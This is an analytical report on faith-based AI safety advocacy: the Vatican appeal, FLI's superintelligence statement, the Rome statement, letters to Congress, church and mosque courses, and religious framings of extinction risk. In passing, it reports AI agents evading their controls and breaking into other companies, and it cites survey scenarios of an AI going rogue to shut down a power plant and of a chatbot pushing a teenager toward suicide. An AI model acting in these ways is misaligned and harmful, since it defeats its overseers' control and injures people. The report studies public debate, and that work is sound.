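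The list of signers grew slowly. The Christian Post counted about a dozen prominent evangelicals at the launch, and Fox News counted 18 signers a week later. FLI's page now lists 32, including Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, and five people from Rodriguez's organization. The others include a retired English vicar, a Latter-day Saint who works on AI partnerships, and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father".

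### The Vatican appeal

The appeal of 12 September 2025 has the best-documented authorship of any of these texts. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, assembled the group for an event of the Fratelli Tutti Foundation. A copy titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists eighteen drafters, including Tegmark, Stuart Russell, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am. Three more people signed. Benanti appears to be the only member of the clergy on the list, so the appeal came mostly from secular experts addressing a religious leader.

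Boersch, an investor and one of the drafters, writes in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that the group met online for several months before the event. He had expected to talk mainly about medical breakthroughs and productivity, but the group mostly discussed risks, including the long-term control of advanced systems and a possible threat to humanity's existence. He also recalls lively arguments about defence and says he does not agree with every recommendation "unreservedly".

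*Fraternity in the age of AI* is addressed to Pope Leo XIV, all global leaders and "all People of Good Will". The drafters agreed on eleven principles, many of which have little to do with extinction. The drafters oppose AI monopolies, legal rights for AI systems and damage to the environment, and they want humans to have a right to live free of AI. The last principle, to avoid "an irresponsible race between corporations and countries" towards more powerful AI, is hard to reconcile with the evangelicals' "We must win".

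The passage on superintelligence comes under the principle that AI must be a tool. FLI calls it a prohibition, though it would bar development only until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public has clearly consented. The drafters also wanted a binding international treaty and an oversight institution with enforcement powers.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicized the appeal in its newsletter, *AI at the Vatican*. It also made a plea for moral leadership there, pointing out that even a new pasta dish has to pass a safety check. Benanti repeated the two conditions under his own name in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer. He also wrote that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight", a weaker demand than a ban.

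### The superintelligence statement and the Rome Joint Statement

FLI organized the next statement itself and released it on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release on FLI's website, lists three religious signers: Moore, Benanti and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Other signers include Nobel laureates, retired national security officials, actors and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. FLI published a poll on the same subject at the same time.

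Even some signers described the demand differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. Kim warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters". Moore repeated the May letter's sentence about tools and uncontrollable machines and added that superintelligent machines were "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". He had become more definite since May, when he and his fellow signers asked for an advisory council.

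Moore and Kim were also in Rome that week for a separate summit of about forty religious leaders, academics and AI experts. The American Security Foundation hosted the summit and, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025), also organized the statement. The foundation's *Organization Overviews* lists an "AI safety communications hub" among its funding priorities.

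Much of the attention at the summit went to how chatbots treat religion. Deseret News (2025) reported that Gong presented a plan by Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities to test whether AI programs portray faiths accurately and respond appropriately to children. The foundation's founder, Tyler Deaton, compared the planned ratings to a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval". Other participants raised the race to AGI, hacking, military uses and child sexual abuse.

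The Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. Its signers were Christians and Jews, including Moore, Kim, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Rabbi David Bashevkin. They also agreed on a red line against superintelligence, quoted in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The table compares this red line with the two earlier wordings.

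| Statement | Date | Condition on safety | Condition on public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican appeal | 12 September 2025 | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "clear and broad public consent" |
| FLI's superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Rome Joint Statement | 22 October 2025 | "until we agree it is safe, controllable" | "desired by the broader public" |

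The Vatican appeal came almost six weeks before FLI's statement and the Rome statement. Those two appeared on the same day if the Rome signing took place on the date Deseret News (2025) reported. Christian Daily dates the signing to 23 October, but Deseret News had a photographer at the ceremony and is probably right. On either date, FLI's statement came no later than the Rome one.

The Vatican appeal and FLI's statement share eleven words, too many to be a coincidence. Tegmark is the obvious link because he helped draft the appeal and leads FLI, though Benanti, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Harari and will.i.am also signed both. FLI may have taken the wording from the appeal, or Tegmark may have brought the Vatican a sentence that FLI was already preparing.

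The Rome wording is looser, but its definition of superintelligence is nearly the same as FLI's. The Rome signers describe AI that can "outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks", and Hardin uses almost identical words. The Vatican drafters, by contrast, had written about technologies that could surpass human intelligence. Moore and Kim must have seen FLI's statement before its release, since they had signed it and supplied quotations for the press release. The Rome drafters have not been named, but they therefore probably knew FLI's text, through Moore or Kim or through the foundation.

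The Rome signers made one substantive change. FLI's statement gives scientists the first say on whether superintelligence is safe, but the Rome signers wrote only that "we" must agree, apparently meaning all of humanity. This gives religious people a part in judging safety as well as in the public's consent. It also makes the condition harder to test, because a survey could measure scientific opinion more easily than everyone's agreement.

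### Letters to Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has promoted letters on decisions Congress was about to make. The first was the Word & Wisdom coalition's letter of 24 November 2025, in which 43 faith leaders told the party leaders of both chambers that they opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. ARI hosts the text, but MacKenzie doesn't say who drafted it, and no drafter is named in the letter.

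The signers argued that those closest to a community are often best placed to judge its needs, and that federal preemption would shut out local lawmakers and "communities of faith and conscience". They wanted protection for children, for workers subject to opaque algorithms, and for people whose images AI turns into pornography without their consent. They also objected that, after the Senate had voted down an earlier attempt at preemption 99–1, its supporters were trying to attach it to a must-pass bill. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it", they wrote. The text, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, never mentions superintelligence or extinction.

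This coalition was broader than the one behind the May letter. Nineteen signers are rabbis. Kim and Salguero signed, as did Mat Staver of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group, and the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. At least four signers came from organizations in FLI's network: Medlir Mema of Organized Intelligence, Zachary Davis of Faith Matters, Alex Sarkissian of the Buddhism & AI Initiative and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. Mema had led the Salt Lake City meeting less than three weeks earlier. FLI's support may have helped these people get to know one another, but the letter is about state powers and children, and they had their own reasons to sign it.

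The second letter, in April 2026, concerned weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Rocco counts 20 signers in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*. They wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees in both chambers of Congress, and Axios was the first outlet to receive the letter. The Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its AI, and Congress was preparing to debate the next defence bill.

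The signers asked for legal limits that would leave the final decision to kill with members of the armed forces, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Pentagon policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the signers objected that this phrase was ill-defined and that the defence secretary could change the policy without asking Congress. They argued that taking a life is a grave act that people must never delegate to a machine. A believer can accept this argument without any view on whether AI will become smarter than humans.

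### What a signature commits a religious body to

A signature usually commits only the signer. A title after the name identifies the signer and may suggest that the institution agrees, but it does not show that anyone else there was asked. On the preemption letter, the title of one signer, Napp Nazworth of the American Values Coalition, is marked as being for identification only. The other signers' titles have no such note, but their organizations did not necessarily vote on the letter.

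Denominations can take a position as a body, as the Southern Baptist Convention did in 2023 when delegates from its churches passed a resolution on AI. None of the letters from 2025 and 2026 appears to have gone through a similar process. Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, signed the letter to Trump, but his signature does not make opposition to uncontrollable AI a doctrine of his church or oblige its pastors to preach about it.

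An organization can also sign in its own name. Dawn reported that the Congress of Christian Leaders signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. This is a stronger commitment than Moore's personal signature, though how much stronger depends on who in the organization had to approve it.

The people a signer represents may learn little of what the text says, as Kim's case shows. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed both October statements, each of which would hold back superintelligence. But the association's account of the Rome summit did not mention superintelligence. It listed the five principles and the protections for children, and it called the document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", which is the name of the Vatican's 2020 declaration. It also linked to the full statement and to a conversation with Tegmark. When participants reaffirmed the statement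 at a second summit, in Athens in 2026, the association again described it by its five principles. Evangelicals who relied on these accounts would not know that Kim had endorsed a red line on superintelligence.

Large membership figures can therefore mislead. Deseret News noted that the participants in Rome came from religions and organizations representing more than two billion people. That figure measures the audience the participants might reach, not how many of those people agree with the statement.

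The Vatican appeal committed the Catholic Church to even less, because it was addressed to the pope and he did not sign it. He had a chance to take up its request in his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, Levin was surprised that the encyclical did not explicitly mention AGI or catastrophic risk, although an earlier Church document from January 2025 had mentioned both.

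## Teaching materials for churches and mosques

A pastor who arranges an evening discussion of AI might reach some churchgoers who would not read a joint letter to Congress. Two programmes supply materials for such evenings. Religious Voices and Responsible AI, the FLI-funded project of AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), has produced one course for churches and another for mosques. The Alliance for Secure AI offers a pastors' handbook, a small-group study and an invitation to join its coalition, Faith Leaders for Secure AI.

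### Who made the two courses

When the project began in October 2025, its organizers argued that clergy often want to address AI but lack good materials suited to their communities. Elizabeth Vish, who leads the work at the Institute for Security and Technology, said in the institute's announcement that the next two years would be "critical". The courses took about a year to produce.

IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists three scholars. Ali-Reza Bhojani teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham in England. Kutter Callaway holds a chair in worship, theology and the arts at Fuller Theological Seminary, an evangelical institution in Pasadena, California. Mark Graves is a director of AI and Faith. Bhojani presumably worked on the Muslim course and Callaway on the Christian one.

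A steering committee joined in March 2026 to advise on partnerships and direction, provide technical and theological knowledge, and help distribute the finished courses. The Institute for Security and Technology announced thirteen members but listed fifteen names. Those listed include a computer scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a retired Deloitte consultant and Mohammed Abdul Aleem of the website IslamiCity. All serve in a personal capacity.

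The Christian course is meant for evangelicals, but only one member, Vincent Bacote of Wheaton College, is listed with an evangelical institution. Four are listed with Catholic universities. An employer is a poor guide to a scholar's own tradition (Mahan Mirza of Notre Dame is a scholar of Islam), but an evangelical pastor will find few familiar institutions on the list. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI is the only member from an AI safety organization.

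Seven of the committee's members are also among the thirteen experts named on AI and Faith's page about its project with the Institute for Security and Technology. The page doesn't separate authors from advisers.

### The pilots

The organizers chose Southern California as the pilot area for churches and the San Francisco and Seattle areas for mosques because each has large religious communities near a technology hub.

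The pilots came late in the project. At the end of June 2026, Vish and Khan wrote that they would turn to the pilots "over the next few months" and publish the courses in November. A group meeting weekly could finish five units by then, but Vish and Khan had little time to rewrite a unit that failed and try it again.

The Institute for Security and Technology thanks eight local partners on its site but names only seven. The four Christian partners are Lake Avenue Church, Reflection Church and Uncommon Voices Collective, all in Pasadena, and Gateway City Church in San Jose, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fuller is also in Pasadena, so Callaway's local contacts may have helped find the first three. The Muslim partners are Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, Zaytuna College in Berkeley and the IMAN Center in Kirkland, near Seattle. Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center is on the steering committee.

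These were favorable places to test a course on AI, because some of the hosts had ties to the people running the project and several are within commuting distance of large technology companies. A church with no such connections, in a town where nobody works in software, would have been a harder and probably more informative test.

The project has published no attendance figures or evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how many people took part or finished, or whether the course made them more or less worried about AI. The only pilot finding on its site is that feedback from hosts helped set the recommended session length. Asking participants the same few questions before the first unit and after the last would have given a rough measure of any change in their worry with little effort. The organizers may have done this without publishing the results.

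### What the courses offer

Both courses are free and have five units. Each unit combines technical basics with religious discussion.

| | Christian course | Muslim course |
|---|---|---|
| For participants | Study guide | Handbook |
| For the person leading | Moderator guide | Facilitator guide and slides |
| Videos | Yes | None listed |
| Recommended time per unit | 1 to 2 hours | 1.5 to 2 hours |
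| Time for all five units | 5 to 10 hours | 7.5 to 10 hours |

The videos in the Christian course work through ethical questions using a "theological interpretation of Scripture". The recommended times differ because of the pilots and the authors' judgment of what each community is used to.

A group can take one unit a week, do the whole course in a weekend, or pick out the parts it needs. The leader can be a member of the clergy, someone with a background in technology, or anyone else who is willing. This makes the course easy to start, but gives a volunteer a good deal of influence over how the group presents the hardest questions. In San Jose or Kirkland, that volunteer could easily work for a company that builds AI.

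In March 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology said the materials would address three areas: knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of rapidly advancing technologies. It promised to cover "technical questions of control and alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also mentioned the danger of placing "undue hope in systems we do not fully understand". The launch announcement had also raised the concern that AI could manipulate people's beliefs and that this might harm faith communities especially.

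The project's declared subjects therefore include loss of control but not extinction. The word "extinction" appears in neither of those announcements, nor on the project page of the Institute for Security and Technology, which states the aim of engaging faith leaders on "the threats and opportunities of AI". A group discussing safety could easily get to human extinction, but the organizers did not advertise the course as being about that.

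Another theme came from the Catholic encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for "digital sobriety", or restraint in using platforms designed to capture attention. Vish and her colleague Fatima Faisal Khan discussed the idea with others at the June meeting on the encyclical in Washington. Khan, who belongs to a Muslim community, connected it with Islamic practices of intention and restraint, while Vish, an active church member, thought of the Christian idea of guarding one's mind. They wrote that the phrase gave them a shared vocabulary for the two courses.

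They also acknowledged that digital sobriety presents AI use as a personal choice, when the problem calls for national and global policy too. This objection is especially strong for loss of control. Putting the phone away at dinner may benefit a believer, but it doesn't affect whether a company builds a machine that nobody can switch off.

### From studying to acting

In the fifth unit, participants decide together how to apply what they have learned. The Institute for Security and Technology tells them that members of a group may, "and likely will", take different approaches. It encourages them to talk about AI at home, in their communities and "at the public and policy level". Participants do not have to endorse a red line or sign anything.

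The course leaves its conclusions open, which one might not expect given that FLI paid for the project from a programme meant to build public pressure on lawmakers. Christians and Muslims who take the course could become well informed and conclude that FLI is wrong. FLI seems to have accepted that risk, perhaps because it expects most people who study the subject to become more concerned.

At the launch, the Institute for Security and Technology also promised a more direct way to take part in politics, a "civic engagement hub" that would list openings for public comment and community consultations. The site that went up in the autumn of 2026 has sections for the two courses, the team and additional resources, but none with that name. The listings may be among the additional resources, or the hub may be added later. Until it is available, a group that wants to influence policy after finishing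 the fifth unit will mostly have to find such opportunities itself.

### The Alliance's handbook and study

The Alliance for Secure AI wrote its materials for pastors, who can take them to their congregations. Its handbook, the second volume of a series called *Pastoral Resources*, contains model policy guidance, ideas for starting sermons, and a closing benediction. The Alliance describes it as a resource both on AI safety and for pastors "thinking through AI in their ministry", so the model policies probably cover a church's own use of AI, such as whether staff may write with a chatbot, rather than legislation.

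The small-group study, *Creatures at the Threshold*, lasts eight weeks and combines scripture, activities and discussion. It covers discipleship, worship and obedience "in the age of AI". These topics come from Christian life, whereas the IST project's three areas are closer to those of a technology ethics course. Loss of control fits easily under "safety". It would be harder to introduce under "worship" or "obedience", though a study could do so through the question of what people owe to the things they make.

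These descriptions come from a draft web page by the Alliance for Secure AI. The page still had a placeholder for a New York Times quotation, so the wording may have changed since. According to the draft, Catholic, mainline Protestant and evangelical leaders "across the country" use the handbook, but it does not include the number of users or the name of any church.

### Joining the coalition

The materials are also a way into the coalition, which leaders can join as individuals or on behalf of a church or denomination. Those who join as individuals receive a digest, invitations and resources, and their names go on a list of signatories. The Alliance offers the institutional option to bishops, seminary leaders and denominational committees acting in their official capacity. Leaders can also take the handbook, the study and the digest without adding their names.

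The Alliance answers four worries it hears from leaders who are considering joining:

- To those who ask whether the coalition is political, it replies that members come from across the spectrum and that nobody has to endorse a party or platform.
- To those who feel they know too little, it says that they need to be a "faithful witness", not a technologist, and that some members joined without knowing what an LLM was (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots).
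- To those with overwhelmed congregations, it says that the digest takes five minutes a month and the gatherings are optional.
- To those who ask what joining obliges them to do, it answers, "Nothing beyond what you choose." There is no fundraising commitment or required public statement, and members can leave at any time.

The first answer is fair about party politics, but the Alliance also writes that lawmakers "will set the rules" and that pastors "will name what they are for", which gives pastors a political role, even if not a partisan one. A cautious pastor might want to know what the Alliance will ask those lawmakers to do, and whether it will mention the coalition's members when it asks. None of the four answers covers this. The draft has a list of signatories but no statement for them to sign, so it is unclear what they support beyond a general concern for human dignity.

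The reassurance about expertise works better for some subjects than for others. A pastor who has supported unemployed and lonely people can speak about work and companionship without knowing how a chatbot works. Whether engineers could keep control of a superintelligence is partly a technical question, and a pastor who preaches on it will eventually face questions from a software engineer in the congregation. The IST courses address this by including some technical teaching in every unit.

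The draft lists personhood, work, surveillance and justice as the questions at stake. It does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. A leader could join because of the concerns it lists and only later learn how much the Alliance worries about more advanced AI.

The Alliance says the coalition is open across traditions, but the members it describes are Catholic, mainline, evangelical, Latter-day Saint and Orthodox. It appeals to "the voice of the church" and to two thousand years of moral imagination. A rabbi or an imam would be welcome to sign but would find little addressed to them. The IST project has a narrower reach, with only two communities so far, but it gave Muslims their own text and authors.

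### Two kinds of result

A coalition can be useful sooner than a course. If Congress took up an AI bill next month, the Alliance could write to every leader on its list the same day. Neither IST nor AI and Faith has a comparable list, and a church that started their course that day might not reach the fifth unit before the vote.

Lawmakers can learn little from the Alliance's membership because the Alliance asks so little of its members. If it counts "private" signatories, its total will include people who have only subscribed to its digest. A senator's staff might reasonably ask how many congregants agree with their pastor. Five or ten hours of discussion in a congregation could answer that question much better than the total does, provided somebody recorded what the participants concluded.

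A church could do both, and Parikh's seat on the steering committee gives the two programmes an easy way to coordinate. There is very little public evidence on either so far. The closest figure to an attendance count for any of this work is the 59 sign-ups for the Alliance's free online gathering in June, and actual attendance may have been lower.

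## Putting extinction-risk arguments into religious language

Safety groups usually tell secular audiences that AI companies are trying to build machines nobody could control, that such machines might kill everyone, and that governments should therefore forbid them. With religious audiences, they call the machine a false god, describe warning about it as a prophet's duty, appeal to human dignity or stewardship rather than survival, and present the ban as a moral red line. A congregation will recognize the argument more easily in this form, but the new wording often changes the claim.

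### The machine as a false god

In the secular argument, the danger comes from a system's competence, whether or not anyone worships it. Max Tegmark went beyond this at the Vatican in October 2024, when he distinguished helpful tools from a "digital god." According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he called pursuing such a god "hubristic" and warned that people could lose control of it, though his own wording may have differed.

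In this line, Tegmark predicts a loss of control and accuses the builders of hubris. Engineers could in principle prove the prediction wrong, but the builders would still be guilty of hubris if the machine worked perfectly.

The Future of Life Institute also uses religious language in its call for grant proposals. Under the heading that covers extinction, it asks what religions think of handing vital decisions to "machines that lack a soul, a moral compass, accountability and human intuition". Secular researchers worry about what an AI system will try to do and hope that better training will fix it, but training would not give it a soul. A believer persuaded by this has a reason to keep such decisions away from machines forever, even if the machines would make them well.

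Jones also finds idolatry among ordinary users. In his essay for *Liberty*, he mentions an engineer who founded a church to worship superintelligence, but he also writes that people already bow to their phones more times a day than a monk can pray. The phone example is more familiar to churchgoers, since most of them own a phone and few have met anyone who wants to build a god.

Comparing AI to an idol is awkward because biblical idols have no power, while FLI fears a machine with far too much. Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see. Someone who hears a preacher call AI an idol could reasonably conclude that it is a fraud and stop worrying about it.

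*The Future and the Artificial* (Chaudhary, 2024), an essay on Islam that FLI published, comes close to this conclusion. Chaudhary compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who only seemed to turn their staffs into serpents. He also retells the Qur'an's account of the golden calf, in which al-Samiri persuades people to melt down their valuables and worship the result because it lows. Chaudhary thinks AI companies have melted down humanity's art and writing in the same way to make language models. He fears that people will believe "exaggerated claims" about them and submit to whoever owns them. He also calls AGI a "fantasy", and if he is right, the first step of the extinction argument fails.

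Some Christians reach a similar conclusion by asking what intelligence is. Benanti considers wisdom a quality of the soul and says confusing it with data processing is "a grave spiritual and ontological error". In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* (September 2026), biophysicist David Watts tells interviewer Milla Ling-Davies that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is "a myth, based upon a materialist ...". He adds that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia.

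Benanti is consistent in opposing superintelligence anyway. A chess program doesn't need a soul to beat a grandmaster, and loss of control requires only that a system be better than people at achieving its goals. Billions of people now depend on electrical systems for food and water, and an AI system could help to spread an engineered disease without any robots, so Watts's point about electricity is weaker than it looks. A preacher who calls AI an idol needs to explain that a system can be competent without being wise, or the congregation may decide that superintelligence is impossible by definition.

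### The watchman's duty

In the Bible, God tells Ezekiel that a watchman who sees an army coming and does not blow his trumpet must answer for the people who die. The Alliance for Secure AI applies this to pastors on a draft page written for them: "Ezekiel was appointed to his post. So were you." The page also says that the prophets called people to name a danger before it arrives.

Secular campaigners usually support a warning with a probability, such as PauseAI US's figure of 1 in 6. If an audience disputed the figure, a pastor with no technical training would probably lose the argument. The watchman in Ezekiel has to warn people in time, so a pastor who takes on that role isn't expected to calculate the odds.

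Ezekiel's watchman sees the army for himself, but a pastor has to rely on what experts report, and the experts disagree. Deuteronomy says people need not fear a prophet whose prediction fails. This test is little use for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply it if the prediction came true. Jonah might be a better model than Ezekiel. He warned Nineveh of its destruction, the people changed their ways, and the city survived, which is the kind of result safety groups want.

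### Survival as dignity or stewardship

On the page, the Alliance mainly complains that companies are building AI faster than anyone can ensure it respects human dignity. Many Christians believe humans have dignity because God made them in his image. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, connects human intelligence with this belief and with the biblical calling to "till" and "keep" the earth, the usual basis for talk of stewardship.

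Dignity covers much more than survival. An employer can violate it with an unfair algorithm, or a company with a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager, without putting the species at risk. This breadth makes it easier to bring people together, but it removes the reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad. Extinction becomes one of many offences against dignity, and a pastor could reasonably address another first.

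Stewardship can even be an argument for building AI. *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology* (Dyer, 2026), another essay for FLI, calls AI "another good gift from God" that people must steward well. Dyer, a professor at Dallas Theological Seminary, thinks AI could reduce dehumanizing labour and help people care for creation, but he also fears that it will concentrate power and cut people off from their sense of calling.

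### From a policy limit to a red line

FLI's October 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that would end once scientists agreed that development was safe and the public supported it. Moral prohibitions don't normally expire. Proof of safety would answer the objection that developers are gambling with other people's lives, but not the objection that making a digital god is idolatry. Religious opponents who hold the second view would disagree with FLI once engineers solved the control problem, though this may not concern FLI, since it doesn't expect a solution soon.

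Dyer applies a biblical building law to AI companies. Deuteronomy requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet, or low wall, around its flat roof, so that the builder does not bear the guilt if somebody falls. Dyer argues that AI companies should likewise test models before release and make them refuse harmful requests, and he wants strong laws to protect the vulnerable. He notes that the duty belongs to the builder, who has the power, rather than to the people who might fall. He adds that being able to build a taller building does not oblige anyone to build it, especially when they cannot balance usefulness and safety. After recent cases of AI agents evading their controls and breaking into other companies, he doubts that companies can still be trusted to set their own safeguards.

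The parapet argument is probably the religious version closest to the secular argument. It requires no view about whether machines have souls, and it allows builders to continue when they have made their work safe. Its weakness is scale, because a parapet brings to mind one person falling off a roof rather than everyone dying at once.

A red line also has to make clear which systems cross it. FLI contrasts tools with "unpredictable and uncontrollable systems designed to replace people wholesale", but many AI agents fall between the two. Dyer mentions one-person companies that run on many agents, and a church member who owns one would want to know whether it crosses the line. FLI also gives a more useful test in the call, which is whether a system is autonomous enough to erode meaningful human control. A denomination could turn that test into a rule more easily than it could a ban on digital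 gods.

### What safety groups leave out and what they put first

Jones tells his Adventist readers that Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "lights out for all of us", but he does not estimate how likely this is, and neither does FLI in its call. Both also leave out the arithmetic that longtermists use. If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, so even a tiny reduction could be worth more than feeding a large city.

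Many believers would find this calculation strange. Kalman (2024), in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, writes that human beings have infinite value, and that infinite values cannot be multiplied and compared in this way. Believers can still care about the distant future. Green (2024), in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, considers the long-term survival of the species a paramount value without relying on an estimate of how many people will live. He ends with the command in Deuteronomy to choose life so that "we and our children may live".

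The omission of transhumanism is more serious because it concerns what a good outcome would be. Some people who fear extinction also hope that a safe superintelligence would one day end ageing and death. Jones writes that transcending death without submitting to God "can be considered blasphemous". A secular ally of FLI could therefore agree fully with his warning about control and still hold the kind of hope he warns his readers against.

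Jones and FLI write at length about children, work, family and religious liberty. Jones describes a boy who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot. FLI asks what mass unemployment would do to family life and religious liberty, and whether believers could still "opt out" of particular technologies. Jones calls religious freedom "a canary in the coal mine" for other concerns, and asks how communities could live together under manipulative AI that is "either controlled by an atheistic elite or spinning out of control".

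This last phrase gives believers two things to fear: a runaway AI system and an elite that wants to control everyone else. Better methods of controlling AI would reduce the first danger but make AI more useful to such an elite. A believer who mainly fears the elite therefore has less reason to support technical safety research and more reason to want companies broken up.

### Starting with present harms

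Some evidence suggests that starting with familiar harms works better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

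Messages about jobs did best overall, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. The study's summary ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was second-worst in some groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against each other, so people may find a warning about extinction moving and still prefer one about their children. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and an unpopular message may have done the same for existential risk.

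Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The first tendency might work differently in church, where people hear about death most weeks. The research they cite suggests that reminders of death make people cling harder to their existing worldview. A believer might therefore trust God to prevent the disaster, or listen more closely to a pastor who explains the warning in terms of their faith. A sample of the general public can't show which response is more common.

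For a pastor, children are probably a better opening topic than jobs. The messages about children performed most consistently. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they did not connect the problem with politics.

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks to a church about chatbots and children may seem to be hiding something. Trippenbach and colleagues state this strategy openly. They describe themselves as moved by "early warnings of mortal danger", and they think much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. They recommend mobilizing people around everyday concerns, which would create demand for policies that also reduce the larger dangers.

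It isn't dishonest to start with a real harm that the audience already cares about, but it is misleading if the speaker then uses their support for a different cause. A pastor who signed up to protect children and later found her name on a campaign against superintelligence would have a fair complaint. FLI mostly avoids this problem. Its call lists extinction second among eight topics, and in his second paragraph Jones raises the possibility that AI could kill everyone. The Alliance is more open to this complaint because its draft page for pastors never mentions superintelligence, though one extra sentence would fix this.

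Campaigners who lead with harms to children also risk winning only child-safety laws. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which FLI also supports. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. Such a law might satisfy most of those people while the companies kept trying to build superintelligence.

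Another of Toscano and Stone's results complicates the case against talking about loss of control. They found that 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. The question was about punishment after a disaster, which is easier to support than a ban beforehand. Even so, people seem willing to take loss of control seriously when the example is concrete, so a speaker may not have to choose between talking about it and talking about harm to children.

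### Surveys of religious language and religious audiences

Toscano and Stone also showed people statements about AI by five public figures, without the names. Pope Leo's won the most agreement, at 60%. He had said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is working against the working man came next, at 44%. Altman's praise of AI for speeding up science got 38%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32%.

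Voters did not know who was speaking, so the pope's office cannot explain his lead. Moral language evidently appeals to them, but his statement was also the easiest to accept, because it called for justice, which few people oppose, whereas Hawley's made an accusation. None of the five statements warned of extinction, so the result does not show how voters would respond to a religious version of that warning.

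Surveys of churchgoers have found widespread worry about AI, mostly about its effect on religion. Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organization, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online in September 2025. According to Christianity Daily, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) counts people as having evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agree with four statements, including that the Bible is their highest authority. The gap suggests that churchgoers with evangelical beliefs would be more open to a warning about AI, but someone who worries about AI-written sermons could have never thought about human survival.

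Another Christian research firm, Barna, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that most people in both groups had that worry but used AI anyway. Talk of false gods therefore appeals to a fear that many Christians already have, though the fear does not seem to change their behavior. Barna also found that only 12% of pastors trusted AI to help people grow spiritually, while practicing Christians trusted it much more. Safety groups that work through pastors may therefore be reaching the people in the church who are easiest to convince.

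A more useful test would randomly assign churchgoers to receive a secular warning about extinction, a religious version of the same warning, or a message about children, and then ask which policies they would support. It would cost little compared with FLI's grants.

### Would God allow it?

Many believers doubt that God would let humanity end this way. The evangelicals who wrote in 2019 that they did not fear what is to come were relying on a similar trust in God. Christians can point to God's promise to Noah that he would never again destroy all life with a flood, and to prophecies in which people are still alive when Christ returns. This objection does not depend on any claim about AI, so more evidence about AI would not answer it.

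Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, told Ling-Davies that the Tower of Babel is a story of human overreach much like AI, but that it also offers hope because it "reminds us of God's continuing plans for humanity". God stops the builders in that story, so a listener might decide to leave the problem of AI to God. Katir (2026), in *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, concedes that malicious use of AI could annihilate mankind but thinks Hindus should still be optimistic because they believe that life has a divine purpose.

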